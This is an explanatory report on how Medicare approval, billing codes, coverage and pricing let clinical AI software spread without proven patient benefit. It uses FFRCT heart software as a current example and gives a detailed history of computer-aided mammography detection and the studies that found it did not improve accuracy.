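# Medicare payment and the adoption of clinical AI without proven benefit

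## How a medical AI tool is approved, coded, covered and paid for

Clinical AI is software that analyses a patient's data to detect or diagnose disease, predict its course or recommend treatment. In the United States, a company can legally sell such a tool, and hospitals can bill for it thousands of times a year, before anyone has shown that patients do better with it. This happened with computer-aided detection (CAD), older software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms and spread through American radiology after Medicare began paying for it.

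Medicare is the public health insurance for people 65 and older and some younger disabled people, and the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) runs it. Before Medicare pays a hospital for a piece of software, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to permit its sale, someone has to issue a billing code, Medicare has to agree to cover the service, and CMS or one of its contractors has to set a price. Each decision has its own test, and a tool can pass all four without any study of whether patients live longer or suffer less.

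One example is HeartFlow's software for fractional flow reserve derived from computed tomography (FFRCT). After a patient with suspected coronary artery disease has a CT scan, the software uses the images to build a three-dimensional model of the coronary arteries and simulate the pressure and flow of blood through them. It then calculates how much a narrowing restricts blood flow, which a cardiologist would otherwise measure by threading a wire into the artery. In 2018, FFRCT became the first stand-alone software of this type that Medicare covered in hospital outpatient departments, according to *Paying for software technologies in Medicare* (2024), a chapter by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payment.

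### Permission to sell, and a code to bill with

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk and generally treats image-analysis software as Class II, meaning low to moderate risk. Most such software reaches the market by one of two routes. For 510(k) clearance, the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate device, and the FDA does not require a clinical trial. If no predicate exists, the manufacturer takes the De Novo route, as HeartFlow did, and may have to supply clinical data showing that the benefits outweigh the risks. The FDA's most stringent review, premarket approval, requires clinical data on safety and effectiveness, but it is for high-risk devices such as pacemakers.

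AdvaMed (2026), the device makers' trade association, counts more than 1,300 AI-enabled devices with FDA authorisation by December 2025. It reports that more than 80 percent of 510(k) submissions succeed each year, compared with less than 50 percent of De Novo submissions, so a manufacturer has good reason to look for a predicate, an older device to which it can claim equivalence. But if nobody has shown that the older device helps patients, equivalence to it cannot show that the new one does.

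Clearance by itself brings in no Medicare money, because Medicare's largely automated claims systems work from five-character billing codes. The American Medical Association (AMA) issues CPT codes for medical services, and CMS issues another set for drugs, supplies and whatever the AMA's list leaves out. Category I CPT codes are for established services, and the AMA's editorial panel looks for wide use by doctors across the country and published literature on clinical efficacy before granting one. Category III codes are temporary and for emerging services, and the panel asks for much less. Hospitals billed for FFRCT under a Category III code, 0503T, in 2022, and by 2024 it had a Category I code, 75580.

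The panel also classifies AI software as assistive, augmentative or autonomous, depending on how much of the interpretation the software performs. The category does not depend on whether the software is beneficial. Medicare also does not have to pay for a service just because it has a code. For example, in April 2022 CMS created a code for prescription behavioural therapy delivered by software, but Medicare generally does not cover such products when they run on a patient's own phone.

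### Coverage, and the phrase "reasonable and necessary"

Coverage is an insurer's decision to pay for a service. Medicare can cover a service only if it belongs to a benefit category in the Medicare statute, such as outpatient hospital care, and the statute does not exclude it. The service must also be "reasonable and necessary for the diagnosis or treatment of illness or injury". Neither the statute nor the regulations list the services that meet this standard. CMS interprets it to mean that a service is safe and effective, not experimental, and appropriate for Medicare's patients. MedPAC points out that CMS need not consider whether the service works better than the alternatives and has no explicit authority to weigh cost-effectiveness.

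CMS can decide whether Medicare covers a service by issuing a national coverage determination, which binds all of Medicare's contractors, the regional companies that process its claims. More often, the contractors write local coverage determinations for their own territories, so coverage can differ between states. Either kind of determination can limit coverage to certain conditions or facilities, and CMS occasionally limits national coverage to patients enrolled in a study.

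Many services never go through a national or local coverage determination. Medicare may pay for a service if it has a billing code and fits a benefit category. MedPAC gives the example of a program that measures the bile ducts and gallbladder on MRI scans. The AMA issued two codes for it, and outpatient departments could bill $950 for it in 2024, although there was no determination of either kind. MedPAC also explains Medicare's coverage of FFRCT by its code and benefit category. Software covered this way must still be "reasonable and necessary" by law, but there may be no published review of whether the evidence meets that standard.

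### Three ways of setting a price

Medicare pays doctors from a fee schedule. CMS scores each service in relative value units (RVUs) for the clinician's work, the expense of running the practice, and malpractice insurance. It adjusts each score for local costs, adds the three together, and multiplies the total by a conversion factor in dollars (KFF, *What to Know About How Medicare Pays Physicians*). The standard factor for 2027 is $32.63 (Kent, *The 2027 physician fee schedule final rule*), so a service worth 10 RVUs would pay about $326 before any local adjustment.

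Software involves very little clinician work, so nearly all of its price has to come from practice expense. CMS divides that into direct costs (nurses' and technicians' time, supplies, equipment) and indirect costs such as rent and administration. The AMA's committee on relative values recommended counting $25 "per click" as a direct cost of LumineticsCore, a program that detects diabetic eye disease. CMS refused and classed the licence fee as an indirect cost, because it uses direct costs to share out indirect ones. Counting the fee as direct would have allocated extra money for rent and administration to a service that needs hardly any of either. But CMS's data on indirect costs came from a survey of 2007 and 2008, when few practices were paying for algorithms, so they do not capture the fee well. For most such software CMS has set no national value and has left the price to its contractors,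 as it did for FFRCT until 2023.

CMS sorts hospital outpatient services into price groups called ambulatory payment classifications (APCs), each containing clinically similar services with similar costs. It estimates those costs by multiplying the charges on hospitals' bills by a cost-to-charge ratio from their cost reports. For example, a charge of $2,000 at a ratio of 0.25 would count as a cost of $500. When a service is too new to have reliable charges, CMS usually works from the manufacturer's figures.

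For each outpatient service, CMS must also choose between separate payment and packaging. Software can earn a fee on top of the fee for the scan or visit, or its cost can be included in the payment for that main service, in which case using it brings in nothing extra. FFRCT was a borderline case. The analysis depends on a CT scan, as an ancillary service would, but CMS decided to pay for it separately because a technician outside the hospital performs it. The 2024 fee was $997 in an outpatient department and $903 under the physician fee schedule. Related products have similar prices. The American College of Cardiology's *Highlights From the 2026 Hospital OPPS Final Rule* (2025) lists a base rate of $950.50 for software that assesses plaque in the coronary arteries.

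CMS accepts that the outpatient payment groups suit software badly. *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service* (Auble, 2026) quotes the agency contrasting services that consume material resources with technologies that run on "proprietary algorithms and scalable non-material costs". An extra CT scan takes up a technician's time and a slot on the machine, while an extra run of an algorithm costs next to nothing to produce. The hospital may still owe the vendor a yearly licence fee, a subscription or a fee per click. In Discoveries in Health Policy's *The 2027 OPPS Proposed Rule* (2026), a consultant says that a per-click fee can look like a cost, a royalty or an incentive to use the software more, depending on the contract.

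Medicare pays a hospital one sum for each inpatient stay. The sum depends on the patient's diagnosis group and is meant to cover everything the hospital provides. The hospital gets nothing extra for using software unless the software qualifies for a new technology add-on payment, which lasts two to three years and generally pays at most 65 percent of the technology's cost. This pricing rule is unusual because it includes a clinical test, which requires that the technology represent a "substantial clinical improvement". Devices with the FDA's Breakthrough designation have been exempt from that test and have only had to show that they are costly. California Hospital Association (2026) reports that CMS is ending the exemption in its rule for fiscal year 2027.

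The add-on also requires a cost per case, which for a subscription depends on how many patients the hospital uses it on. An $80,000 annual licence works out to $160 a patient for 500 patients and $10 for 8,000. CMS faced this problem with ContaCT, stroke-detection software that was the first AI product to receive the add-on, and has since relied on manufacturers' estimates for subscribing hospitals. According to the *FY2027 IPPS Final Rule Detailed Summary*, CMS sought comments on the right method and acknowledged that subscription and AI products may differ from more discrete items.

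### A ladder of evidence

"Evidence that the software works" can mean at least five things, which are easiest to understand as rungs of a ladder. Each rung is listed here with the kind of study it would require for FFRCT.

1. **Accuracy of the software alone.** Researchers run the program on stored scans and compare its figures with wire measurements from the same arteries.
2. **Reader study.** Cardiologists interpret a prepared set of scans with and without the software's figure, and researchers compare the two sets of answers.
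3. **Accuracy in practice.** Researchers follow ordinary patients at ordinary hospitals and check whether diagnoses made with the software are right more often than diagnoses made without it.
4. **Change in treatment.** Researchers count how often the figure leads a doctor to order, or call off, an invasive test or a stent.
5. **Patient outcome.** A trial assigns patients at random to diagnosis with or without the software, then counts heart attacks, deaths and needless procedures.

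A tool can succeed at one level of evidence and fail at the next. A prepared set of test cases usually contains far more disease than a normal day's work, and readers who know they are in a study may attend to the software more carefully than they would at the end of a shift. An accurate figure may leave the doctor's plan unchanged, or change it for the worse if it reveals narrowings that would never have troubled the patient and leads to unnecessary procedures.

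The four decisions mostly concern the lower rungs. A manufacturer can obtain 510(k) clearance without any clinical trial, and Medicare can begin to pay based on a code and a benefit category. A Category I code has a higher standard because it requires literature on efficacy, but that literature need not reach the fifth rung.

### What the hospital earns

A hospital that is thinking of buying the software can work out the financial side in one line:

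yearly margin = (fee × billed uses) − licence and staff cost

As an invented example, suppose a hospital would use a program on 4,000 scans a year, paying $80,000 for the licence and $20,000 for staff time.

| How Medicare pays | Fee income | Licence and staff | Yearly margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fee of $50 per use | $200,000 | $100,000 | +$100,000 |
| Packaging | $0 | $100,000 | −$100,000 |
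| Fixed payment per patient | $0 | $100,000 | −$100,000, before any change in the cost of care |

With the separate fee, the hospital breaks even at 2,000 uses, and each use after that adds $50. Under packaging, the same purchase loses money unless the software saves money elsewhere, such as by reducing the time a radiologist spends on each scan.

The last row applies to organisations that receive a fixed sum for each patient, as private Medicare Advantage plans do. They must pay for the patient's care out of that sum, and they keep what they save. If the program spares 200 patients a $750 follow-up test, the organisation saves $150,000 and its margin rises to +$50,000. If the program instead finds 100 patients who need a $1,000 treatment, the margin falls to −$200,000, even though those patients may benefit greatly.

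The formula does not include clinical benefit. The hospital makes $100,000 whether the program in the first row prevents forty heart attacks a year or none, because the fee, the number of uses, the licence and the staff cost are the same in both cases. A fixed payment per patient rewards better health only indirectly, when better health lowers the cost of care that the same organisation is still paying for.

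Doctors and hospitals care about more than the margin, and a separate fee does not guarantee that anyone will use a product. MedPAC found seven software products with separate outpatient payment in 2022. Hospitals billed for FFRCT 8,665 times that year, for $8.4 million. Two of the others had fewer than 100 uses each, and the remaining four had none.

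## How computer-aided mammography spread after Medicare began paying for it

A screening mammogram is a set of breast X-rays taken of a woman who has no symptoms. In the late 1990s, most were still on film. To use CAD, a facility scanned the films and ran software on the digital images. The software searched for patterns that can indicate cancer, mainly clusters of tiny calcium deposits and dense masses, and marked each suspicious spot on a copy of the mammogram.

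CAD left the diagnosis to the radiologist. Radiologists were supposed to read the mammogram unaided first, then look at the software's marks and decide whether any justified calling the woman back for more tests. They were not supposed to dismiss something worrying they had already seen because the software hadn't marked it. The software put about two to four false marks on each woman's images, while screening found cancer in about four or five women per thousand, so radiologists had to dismiss almost all the marks.

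### From FDA approval to a Medicare fee

The FDA approved the first CAD system for mammography, R2 Technology's ImageChecker, in 1998. The favourable evidence at the time came from prepared sets of mammograms, which provide relatively weak evidence. In December 2000 ImageChecker was still the only CAD system with FDA approval for breast imaging, according to *Higher digital reimbursements are no help for standard mammography* (2000), an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

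That month Congress passed the *Medicare, Medicaid, and SCHIP Benefits Improvement and Protection Act of 2000*. Section 104 raised Medicare's payment for two kinds of mammogram. For images taken digitally, without film, Medicare would pay 150 percent of its rate for a diagnostic mammogram, the more detailed examination for women with symptoms or a suspicious earlier result. It would pay an extra $15 when a facility converted a film mammogram to digital form and analysed it with software "to identify possible problem areas", which is what CAD does. Both increases applied from 1 April to 31 December 2001, and the health secretary then had to decide whether the new technologies needed their own billing codes.

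Congress wrote the payment into law, so Medicare's administrators did not have to judge whether CAD was "reasonable and necessary". The act's definition of a new technology refers to better test performance and an advance "expected to significantly improve the treatment of medicare beneficiaries". Because an expectation was enough, no manufacturer had to show that women did better when radiologists used CAD.

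In 2001 the bonus was often less than $15. CMS, then named the Health Care Financing Administration, told its contractors in *Payment Revisions For Diagnostic and Screening Mammograms Performed With New Technologies* (2001) to pay the lowest of three amounts: the facility's actual charge, the local fee for a diagnostic mammogram, or $84.23, which was the usual limit of $69.23 for a screening mammogram plus the $15. AuntMinnie put the average diagnostic fee at about $81, so in an average area CAD added about $12 to the payment.

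In 2002 Medicare moved screening mammography to the physician fee schedule, and computer-aided detection (CAD) had its own add-on code, 76085. AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003) gives the fee as $17.14 in 2002 and $19.13 from March 2003. The 2002 figure looks like a misprint for $17.74, since the article also lists the fee's two parts, $3.26 for the radiologist's interpretation and $14.48 for equipment and staff, which add up to $17.74. The 7.8 percent increase it reports is also correct only if the 2002 fee was $17.74.

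The act and the pricing rule show that Medicare began paying for CAD on 1 April 2001, and AJMC's *Computer-Aided Mammograms Increase Medicare Cost-Burden* (2014) gives the same date. Some histories of CAD instead date the first payments to 2002, when the method of payment changed and the amount rose by a few dollars.

### Who wanted the fee

The best-documented lobbying in 2000 was about digital mammography machines, which were in the same provision as CAD. Diagnostic Imaging's *Digital mammography payments bill splits vendors and ACR* describes bills from that September that would have set the payment for a digital screening mammogram at $155, more than twice the rate for film. Morgan Nields, chief executive of Fischer Imaging, said his company and GE Medical Systems backed the bills, though GE would not confirm this. GE already sold a digital machine, and Fischer was developing one. The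 Susan G. Komen Breast Cancer Foundation, a patient advocacy group, also supported the bills, and its policy director spoke of the technology's "amazing potential".

The American College of Radiology opposed the extra payment for computer-aided mammography, although radiologists stood to receive part of the money. It wanted Congress to raise payment for all mammography and objected to tying the increase to equipment that independent researchers had not shown to be better. Its chairman, Harvey Neiman, wrote to the House that the provision could suggest "corporate interests, rather than scientific study" would determine medical appropriateness.

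Joshua Fenton, a family physician at the University of California, Davis, and his colleagues wrote that CAD manufacturers saw Medicare coverage as critical to early marketing and lobbied Congress for it, according to Health Imaging's *AIM: Medicare coverage fuels mammo CAD usage* (2010). They added that members of Congress may have feared appearing to deny women an advance in breast cancer screening. Congress had closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and had no body of its own to assess the medical evidence.

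### What the adoption figures count

Most figures for the spread of CAD come from Medicare billing records. Fenton's group estimated its use for 2001 to 2003 and later extended the series to 2009 in a research letter. The ASCO Post's *Effect of Computer-Aided Detection in Mammography Screening on Cost and DCIS Diagnosis* summarises that letter. *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (Rao, Levin and colleagues, 2010) counted the claims of all patients in traditional Medicare nationwide. *External Validation of Medicare Claims Codes for Digital Mammography and Computer-Aided Detection* (Fenton, Zhu and colleagues, 2012) compared claims with records from mammography registries in four states.

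The 92 percent figure for 2016 comes from a survey by John Keen, a radiologist at Cook County's public hospital in Chicago, and his colleagues. HospiMedica's *Computer-Aided Detection Overused in Mammography Screening* (2017) reports that they drew a random sample of 400 from about 8,500 certified facilities and contacted them in 2008, 2011 and 2016.

| Source | What it counts | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
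| Health Imaging | Screening mammograms with CAD, Medicare patients aged 68 to 89 | 4.8% (2001) | 26.9% (2003) |
| The ASCO Post | Screening mammograms with CAD, Medicare patients | 3.5% (2001) | 79.7% (2009) |
| Rao and colleagues | Screening mammograms with CAD, all of traditional Medicare | 39% (2004) | 74% (2008) |
| Fenton and colleagues | All mammograms with CAD, Medicare patients in four states' registries | 27.8% (2003) | 56.7% (2006) |
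| HospiMedica | Facilities using CAD, among those with digital mammography | 91.4% (2008) | 92.3% (2016) |

Keen's percentages exclude facilities that still used film, and they hardly changed in eight years. The 92 percent therefore cannot be the peak of a rise from below 5 percent, though it is often quoted that way. A facility also counts as a user in these percentages regardless of how many of its mammograms it ran through the software.

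The billing records also contain errors. Fenton and colleagues found that claims correctly identified 96.6 percent of the mammograms with CAD but only 86.7 percent of those without it. In 2003, the registries had recorded about a quarter of the mammograms with a CAD code as read without CAD. Some of these mismatches may be errors in the registries, but the claims probably overstate CAD use somewhat, especially in the early years. Still, the rise from under 5 percent to almost 80 percent is far too large for miscoding to explain.

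### What CAD earned and what it cost

MD+DI's *Do Unproven CAD Tools Get the Benefit of Reimbursement?* (2010) reports that installing CAD could cost more than $100,000. At the 2003 Medicare fee of $19.13 per mammogram, a facility would recover $100,000 after about 5,230 mammograms, not counting maintenance and staff time. If an outside radiologist received the $3.31 for interpretation, the facility would keep $15.82 per mammogram and need about 6,320.

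Nearly the whole fee was profit once a facility broke even, but how long that took depended on what other insurers paid. In the mid-2010s American facilities performed about 38.8 million mammograms a year, an average of about 4,600 each. A facility of that size would break even in about 14 months if every insurer paid what Medicare paid in 2003. If only Medicare paid, and a third of the mammograms were for its patients, breaking even would take almost three and a half years.

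Extra income was welcome because mammography paid badly. Feig (2005) wrote in *The economics of breast imaging* that breast imaging often lost money for radiology practices, which had to subsidise it from their other work. A preliminary study of seven large institutions, reported by AuntMinnie in 2000, found that Medicare's rates would have to triple for them to break even.

Medicare paid about $19.5 million in fees for computer-aided detection (CAD) in 2003. The ASCO Post puts CAD fees for 2001 to 2009 at $163 million. It also lists about $54 million for follow-up tests and procedures that Fenton's group attributed to CAD, and $62 million for treating ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts.

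A much larger figure, more than $400 million a year, appears in many accounts of CAD, including UCLA Health's summary of an editorial by the researchers Joann Elmore and Christoph Lee. It comes from a 2015 estimate of fees alone, across all insurers. The estimate starts from 38.8 million mammograms a year, about 80 percent of them for screening. In a large group of registries, 83 percent of screening mammograms were digital and read with CAD. By then Medicare paid roughly $7 for CAD, and many private insurers paid more than $20.

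These numbers produce the $400 million total. They imply about 25.8 million screening mammograms with CAD a year. Medicare patients receive about a third of all screening mammograms, according to Fenton and colleagues. At $7 each, their share comes to about $60 million, and the other two-thirds at $20 each come to about $344 million. Private insurers therefore paid about 85 percent of the total. Their share is also the least certain part of the estimate, because the calculation applies the $20 rate to all non-Medicare mammograms, although only "many" insurers paid it. AuntMinnie's *FFDM reimbursement money still matters* (2008) reports that UnitedHealthcare, for example, stopped paying for CAD in January 2008 after an unfavourable study.

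A second $400 million figure, unrelated to the yearly estimate, sometimes appears in accounts of this history. The Gray Sheet's *Medicare Giveback Package Includes $1.5 Bil. For Screening Initiatives* gives $400 million as the projected five-year cost of the 2000 legislation's higher payment for mammography with new technologies.

### Whether the fee caused the spread

The timing suggests that Medicare payment increased the use of computer-aided detection (CAD). CAD had been on the market for almost three years when Medicare began paying for it, and radiologists were using it for fewer than one in twenty Medicare screening mammograms. Two years later they were using it for about one in four. Fenton told Health Imaging that its use "skyrocketed" after Congress acted, despite uncertainty about how safe and effective it was in ordinary practice. But a slow start followed by rapid growth would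 be expected even if the fee had made no difference, because new equipment usually spreads that way and only one CAD product was approved until at least the end of 2000.

The move from film to digital mammography, the most obvious rival explanation, cannot explain the early growth of CAD. CAD was easier to use with a digital machine because nobody had to scan the films, but Fenton and colleagues note that Medicare did not pay for both digital mammography and CAD on the same examination until 2004. CMS's *Transmittal 60* (2004) covers new CAD codes for film and digital mammograms. In the four-state data for 2003, 27.8 percent of mammograms had CAD and only 8.3 percent were digital. Even if every digital mammogram had CAD, more than two-thirds of the CAD readings were of film. By 2006, 56.7 percent of mammograms had CAD and 23.1 percent were digital, so film still accounted for more than half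 of the CAD readings.

Digital machines explain more of the later growth. The share of certified facilities with one rose from 29 percent in 2007 to 82 percent in 2012, and in Keen's surveys nine in ten digital facilities used CAD. Payment also contributed to this, because the same act of Congress had raised Medicare's rate for digital mammograms. Etta Pisano, then chief of breast imaging at the University of North Carolina, predicted in 2000 that the law would drive practices to buy digital machines, and told AuntMinnie, "We do not know that it is better."

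Radiologists also had reasons to want CAD that had little to do with the fee. A missed breast cancer can lead to a malpractice suit, and Keen suggested to HospiMedica that a court might treat CAD as the standard of care. The literature review *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* reports a survey by Onega and colleagues in which 65 percent of radiologists thought that CAD reassured the person reading the mammogram and 55 percent thought that it improved cancer detection. Favourable clinical results appeared in 2001, the year payment began, and enthusiasts came to believe that CAD could raise the number of cancers found by about a fifth. Manufacturers also advertised CAD, but they considered Medicare coverage critical to their marketing, so it is hard to treat the marketing as a separate cause.

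These motives are hard to test because, unlike the fee, none has a clear start date. Fear of lawsuits, for instance, existed before 2001 and may have grown as CAD became common, since a radiologist without CAD would then have seemed more open to a lawsuit. In that case, the fee could have started an adoption process that later continued without it.

The later history fits this idea fairly well. Medicare's payment fell from $19.13 in 2003 to roughly $7 by 2015, yet the share of digital facilities using CAD stayed above 90 percent in all three of Keen's surveys. Private insurers' higher fees may have helped keep it there. But a facility that has already bought the software saves almost nothing by switching it off, so it may keep using it for a small fee or none. Keen and colleagues told Radiology Business that CAD use also persisted because radiologists believed it was good at finding tiny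 calcium deposits, and that some radiologists may not have known of the unfavourable studies or accepted them.

Payment may also have influenced who bought CAD. Rao and colleagues found that private offices used it for 81 percent of their Medicare screening mammograms in 2008, compared with 70 percent in hospital facilities. Radiologists who own their equipment receive both the equipment and interpretation parts of the fee, so a financial motive would produce a gap in this direction. However, the gap is modest, and offices and hospitals differ in many other ways.

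Britain's national screening programme provides a partial comparison, since it had no equivalent of the American add-on fee. Guerriero and colleagues calculated that the costs of CAD there, including equipment, training and extra assessments, exceeded the savings in reading time at any volume of screening, according to *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*. A programme that had to bear those costs itself had no financial reason to buy CAD. However, their study does not give the number of British clinics that used the software. In Britain, the alternative to one reader with CAD was two human readers, whereas in the United States it was usually one radiologist without CAD.

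A proper test of the fee's effect would compare similar facilities that stood to earn different amounts from CAD at the same time, such as those with many Medicare patients and those with few, starting well before April 2001. If the fee drove adoption, the facilities with many Medicare patients should have bought CAD sooner. Researchers would also have to record when each facility bought a digital machine, what its private insurers paid and how great its risk of lawsuits was. UnitedHealthcare's withdrawal in 2008 offered another opportunity, because facilities with many of its members lost more income than others did. None of the adoption studies described here makes such a comparison, so the size of the fee's effect remains unknown. On this evidence, the fee probably led facilities to buy CAD earlier and in larger numbers while film was still the norm, but it explains less about why they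 kept using it.

### The end of separate payment

The AMA's editorial panel deleted the two CAD codes then in use, 77051 and 77052, effective 1 January 2017. Its new mammography codes include CAD "when performed", so a facility bills the same code whether or not it uses the software. A notice to doctors from the New York insurer EmblemHealth (2016) gives this date and says CMS would adopt the change at the same time.

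Many accounts nevertheless say that Medicare stopped paying in 2018, although separate payment had ended a year earlier. The confusion probably comes from a delay in changing the billing codes. CMS's claims system could not yet process the AMA's new codes, so for 2017 CMS kept three of its own older codes and rewrote their descriptions to include CAD. It adopted the AMA's code numbers on 1 January 2018, as ICD10monitor's *Radiology question for the week of January 23 2017* (2017) explains.

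It is harder to establish whether the payment for CAD disappeared along with the codes. The AMA's committee on relative values had recommended new figures for the staff, supplies and equipment a mammogram requires. CMS calculated that these could cut the technical part of the payment, which covers such costs, by up to half, so it proposed adopting the new coding without the new figures to avoid disrupting patients' access to mammography, according to AuntMinnie's *How to prepare for radiology coding changes in 2017* (2016). In the final rule, CMS left the technical payment for "mammography with CAD" unchanged and kept the existing value for screening mammography, as AuntMinnie's *Final 2017 MPFS rule has some good news for radiology* reports.

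If both parts of the mammogram's fee stayed the same, facilities lost the add-on of about $7 and CMS did not raise the fee to replace it. Alternatively, the unchanged amount for "mammography with CAD" may already have included the add-on. Either way, facilities avoided a much larger cut to the mammogram's fee, and Medicare no longer paid them extra for using CAD.

Under the new codes, a claim for a mammogram looks the same with or without CAD, so researchers can no longer measure its use from billing records. Keen's last survey was in 2016, so it is hard to tell how much the fee mattered, even though the extra income for using CAD ended on a known date. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* (2021) states that American radiologists were still reading most screening mammograms with CAD several years after the separate fee ended. A collapse in use is therefore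 unlikely, but a smaller decline could have gone unnoticed.

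## What studies of computer-aided mammography found

When Medicare began paying for computer-aided detection (CAD) in April 2001, most of the evidence for it came from old mammograms on which radiologists had missed a cancer. Over the next fourteen years, researchers studied CAD in ordinary American practice, and the largest comparisons showed no gain in accuracy.

Most of these studies use the same few measures. Sensitivity is the percentage of women with breast cancer whose mammogram the radiologist judged suspicious. Specificity is the percentage of women without cancer whose mammogram the radiologist judged normal. The recall rate is the percentage of all screened women whom the radiologist calls back for more tests. Most recalled women do not have cancer, so their recalls are false positives. *Computer-Aided Detection Mammograms Finds Cancers Earlier but Increases Risk of False Positives*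 (2013) explains that a false positive usually means worry and more appointments, and possibly a biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue for testing.

To calculate sensitivity, researchers also need to know which cancers the radiologist missed. They have to follow the women for about a year and count the interval cancers, which are found after a normal reading but before the next screening.

### Studies of missed cancers

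FDA (1998) based its approval of ImageChecker, the first CAD system, on the manufacturer's own studies of more than 40,000 mammograms. The agency told the press that the device raised radiologists' detection from about 80 of every 100 cancers to almost 88. It estimated that radiologists overlooked about half of the 20 cancers they missed and that the other half looked benign. If CAD helped only with the overlooked cancers, it would have had to catch almost eight in ten of them to produce that gain.

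A retrospective study from 2000 was even more favourable. Radiologists had missed 21 percent of cancers, and CAD could have reduced that by 77 percent, according to the review *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*. That would have left about 5 percent of cancers missed. But a retrospective study can show only that the software marks a missed cancer, not that a radiologist who does not know the cancer is there would act on the mark.

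Radiologists also read differently in such studies. For *Improvement in sensitivity of screening mammography with computer-aided detection* (2003), three radiologists reviewed 377 mammograms that others had read as normal or benign 9 to 24 months before the woman's cancer diagnosis. They recommended more tests for 313 of them. In 177 cases, the suspicious area matched the site of the later cancer, and the researchers counted these as missed cancers. In the other 136, more than a third of all the mammograms, the area did not match. Radiologists in ordinary American screening call back about one woman in ten for more tests, so the reviewers were probably much quicker to suspect cancer than they would have been at work.

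### The first results from ordinary patients

In 2001, Freer and Ulissey published a prospective study of 12,860 women at one community breast centre. For each woman, the radiologist recorded a reading without CAD, then looked at the software's marks and recorded another. With CAD, radiologists found 49 cancers instead of 41, an increase of 19.5 percent, and the recall rate rose from 6.5 to 7.7 percent. The proportion of biopsies that found cancer stayed at 38 percent. The share of cancers at an early stage rose from 73 to 78 percent, which implies that all eight extra cancers were early. Radiologists therefore recalled about 19 more women for each extra cancer, which many doctors would consider worthwhile.

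The design favoured CAD, though. Radiologists recorded a reading before they saw the software's marks, and they were not allowed to cancel a recall just because the software had left the spot unmarked. The marks could therefore only add cancers, so the study could show a gain or no change but not a loss. It also could not show whether radiologists read less carefully the first time because they knew they would look again. The whole gain came from eight women, and with three fewer it would have been 12 percent.

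Later studies found smaller effects. *Screening mammograms*, by Morton, Whaley and colleagues, used the same method on 21,349 mammograms and reported that CAD increased cancer detection by 7.6 percent. In 2004, David Gur's group at the University of Pittsburgh found no statistically significant change in recall or cancer detection with CAD. In *Computer-aided detection of breast cancer*, an editorial on Gur's results, Elmore and Carney wrote that the results showed how hard it was to move from the "retrospective, enriched test situations" behind FDA approval to actual screening.

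### Before and after CAD at American facilities

Joshua Fenton, whose billing studies traced the spread of CAD, also led two large studies of its accuracy. The first, published in 2007, covered 222,135 women and 429,345 mammograms at 43 facilities in Washington State, New Hampshire and Colorado from 1998 to 2002. Seven of the facilities adopted CAD during those years, all using ImageChecker. The researchers compared these seven before and after adoption, and compared readings with and without CAD across all 43. They linked the mammograms to cancer registries to count the cancers that radiologists had missed.

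Fenton's group then studied 1.6 million mammograms of more than 680,000 women, taken at 90 facilities in seven states from 1998 to 2006. Yee (2011) reports in *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* that 25 of the facilities adopted CAD and used it for an average of 28 months during the study.

| | 2007 study, before CAD | 2007 study, with CAD | 2011 study, before CAD | 2011 study, with CAD |
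|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives among women without cancer | 9.8% | 12.8% | 8% | 9% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Invasive cancers found per 1,000 | 2.98 | 2.63 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| In situ cancers found per 1,000 | 1.17 | 1.57 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

In the 2007 study, specificity fell from 90.2 to 87.2 percent, the recall rate rose from 10.1 to 13.2 percent, and biopsies rose by a fifth, from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms. These changes were all far too large to be chance. Sensitivity rose from 80.4 to 84.0 percent, but that could easily have been chance, because only 156 women with cancer had a mammogram at these facilities after CAD arrived. The researchers estimated that CAD led radiologists to recall 157 women, and to biopsy 15, for each additional cancer detected, about eight times as many recalls per cancer as in Freer and Ulissey's study.

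Overall accuracy, which takes into account both missed cancers and false alarms, was 0.919 without CAD and 0.871 with it. This measure is roughly the probability that a radiologist will rate a mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than one without.

The 2011 study had enough cancers to examine their size and stage as well as their number. If CAD had led radiologists to find invasive cancers earlier, the tumours should have been smaller. They averaged 18.6 millimetres before CAD and 19.4 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The share that had not spread to the lymph nodes was 73 percent before CAD and 74 percent with it. Radiologists found fewer cancers per 1,000 mammograms after CAD arrived, but this does not mean that CAD made them miss more, because the number found also depends on how many of the women have cancer. Sensitivity for invasive cancer was similar with and without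 CAD.

### The 2015 study of digital mammograms

The mammograms in Fenton's two studies were mostly or entirely on film. A study published in 2015 used only digital ones, from 66 facilities in five regional registries. It compared 495,818 screening mammograms read with CAD with 129,807 read without it between 2003 and 2009, in 323,973 women aged 40 to 89. A total of 271 radiologists read them, and the women had 3,159 breast cancers within a year of screening.

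Sensitivity was 85.3 percent with CAD and 87.3 percent without it, and specificity was 91.6 and 91.4 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women with CAD and 4.1 without it. The study's rates, which allow for differences between radiologists, give these approximate counts for 10,000 women screened once:

| Among 10,000 screened women | With CAD | Without CAD |
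|---|---|---|
| Recalled for more tests | 870 | 910 |
| Recalled, but had no cancer | 830 | 870 |
| Cancers found | 41 | 41 |
| – invasive | 29 | 31 |
| – in situ | 12 | 10 |
| Cancers missed and diagnosed within a year | 8 | 6 |

Of the differences in the table, only the one for in situ cancers was statistically significant. Radiologists found 41 cancers per 10,000 readings both with and without CAD. Had CAD raised detection by a fifth, as its enthusiasts expected, they would have found 49 with it. Unlike the 2007 study, this one found no increase in recalls, so CAD appears to have been more ineffective than harmful on digital mammograms.

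The results were worse for CAD among the 107 of the 271 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without it, often because they worked at more than one site. Their sensitivity was 83.3 percent with CAD and 89.6 percent without it. About 47 in 10,000 women have a cancer to find, so this difference would mean about three more missed cancers per 10,000 women with CAD.

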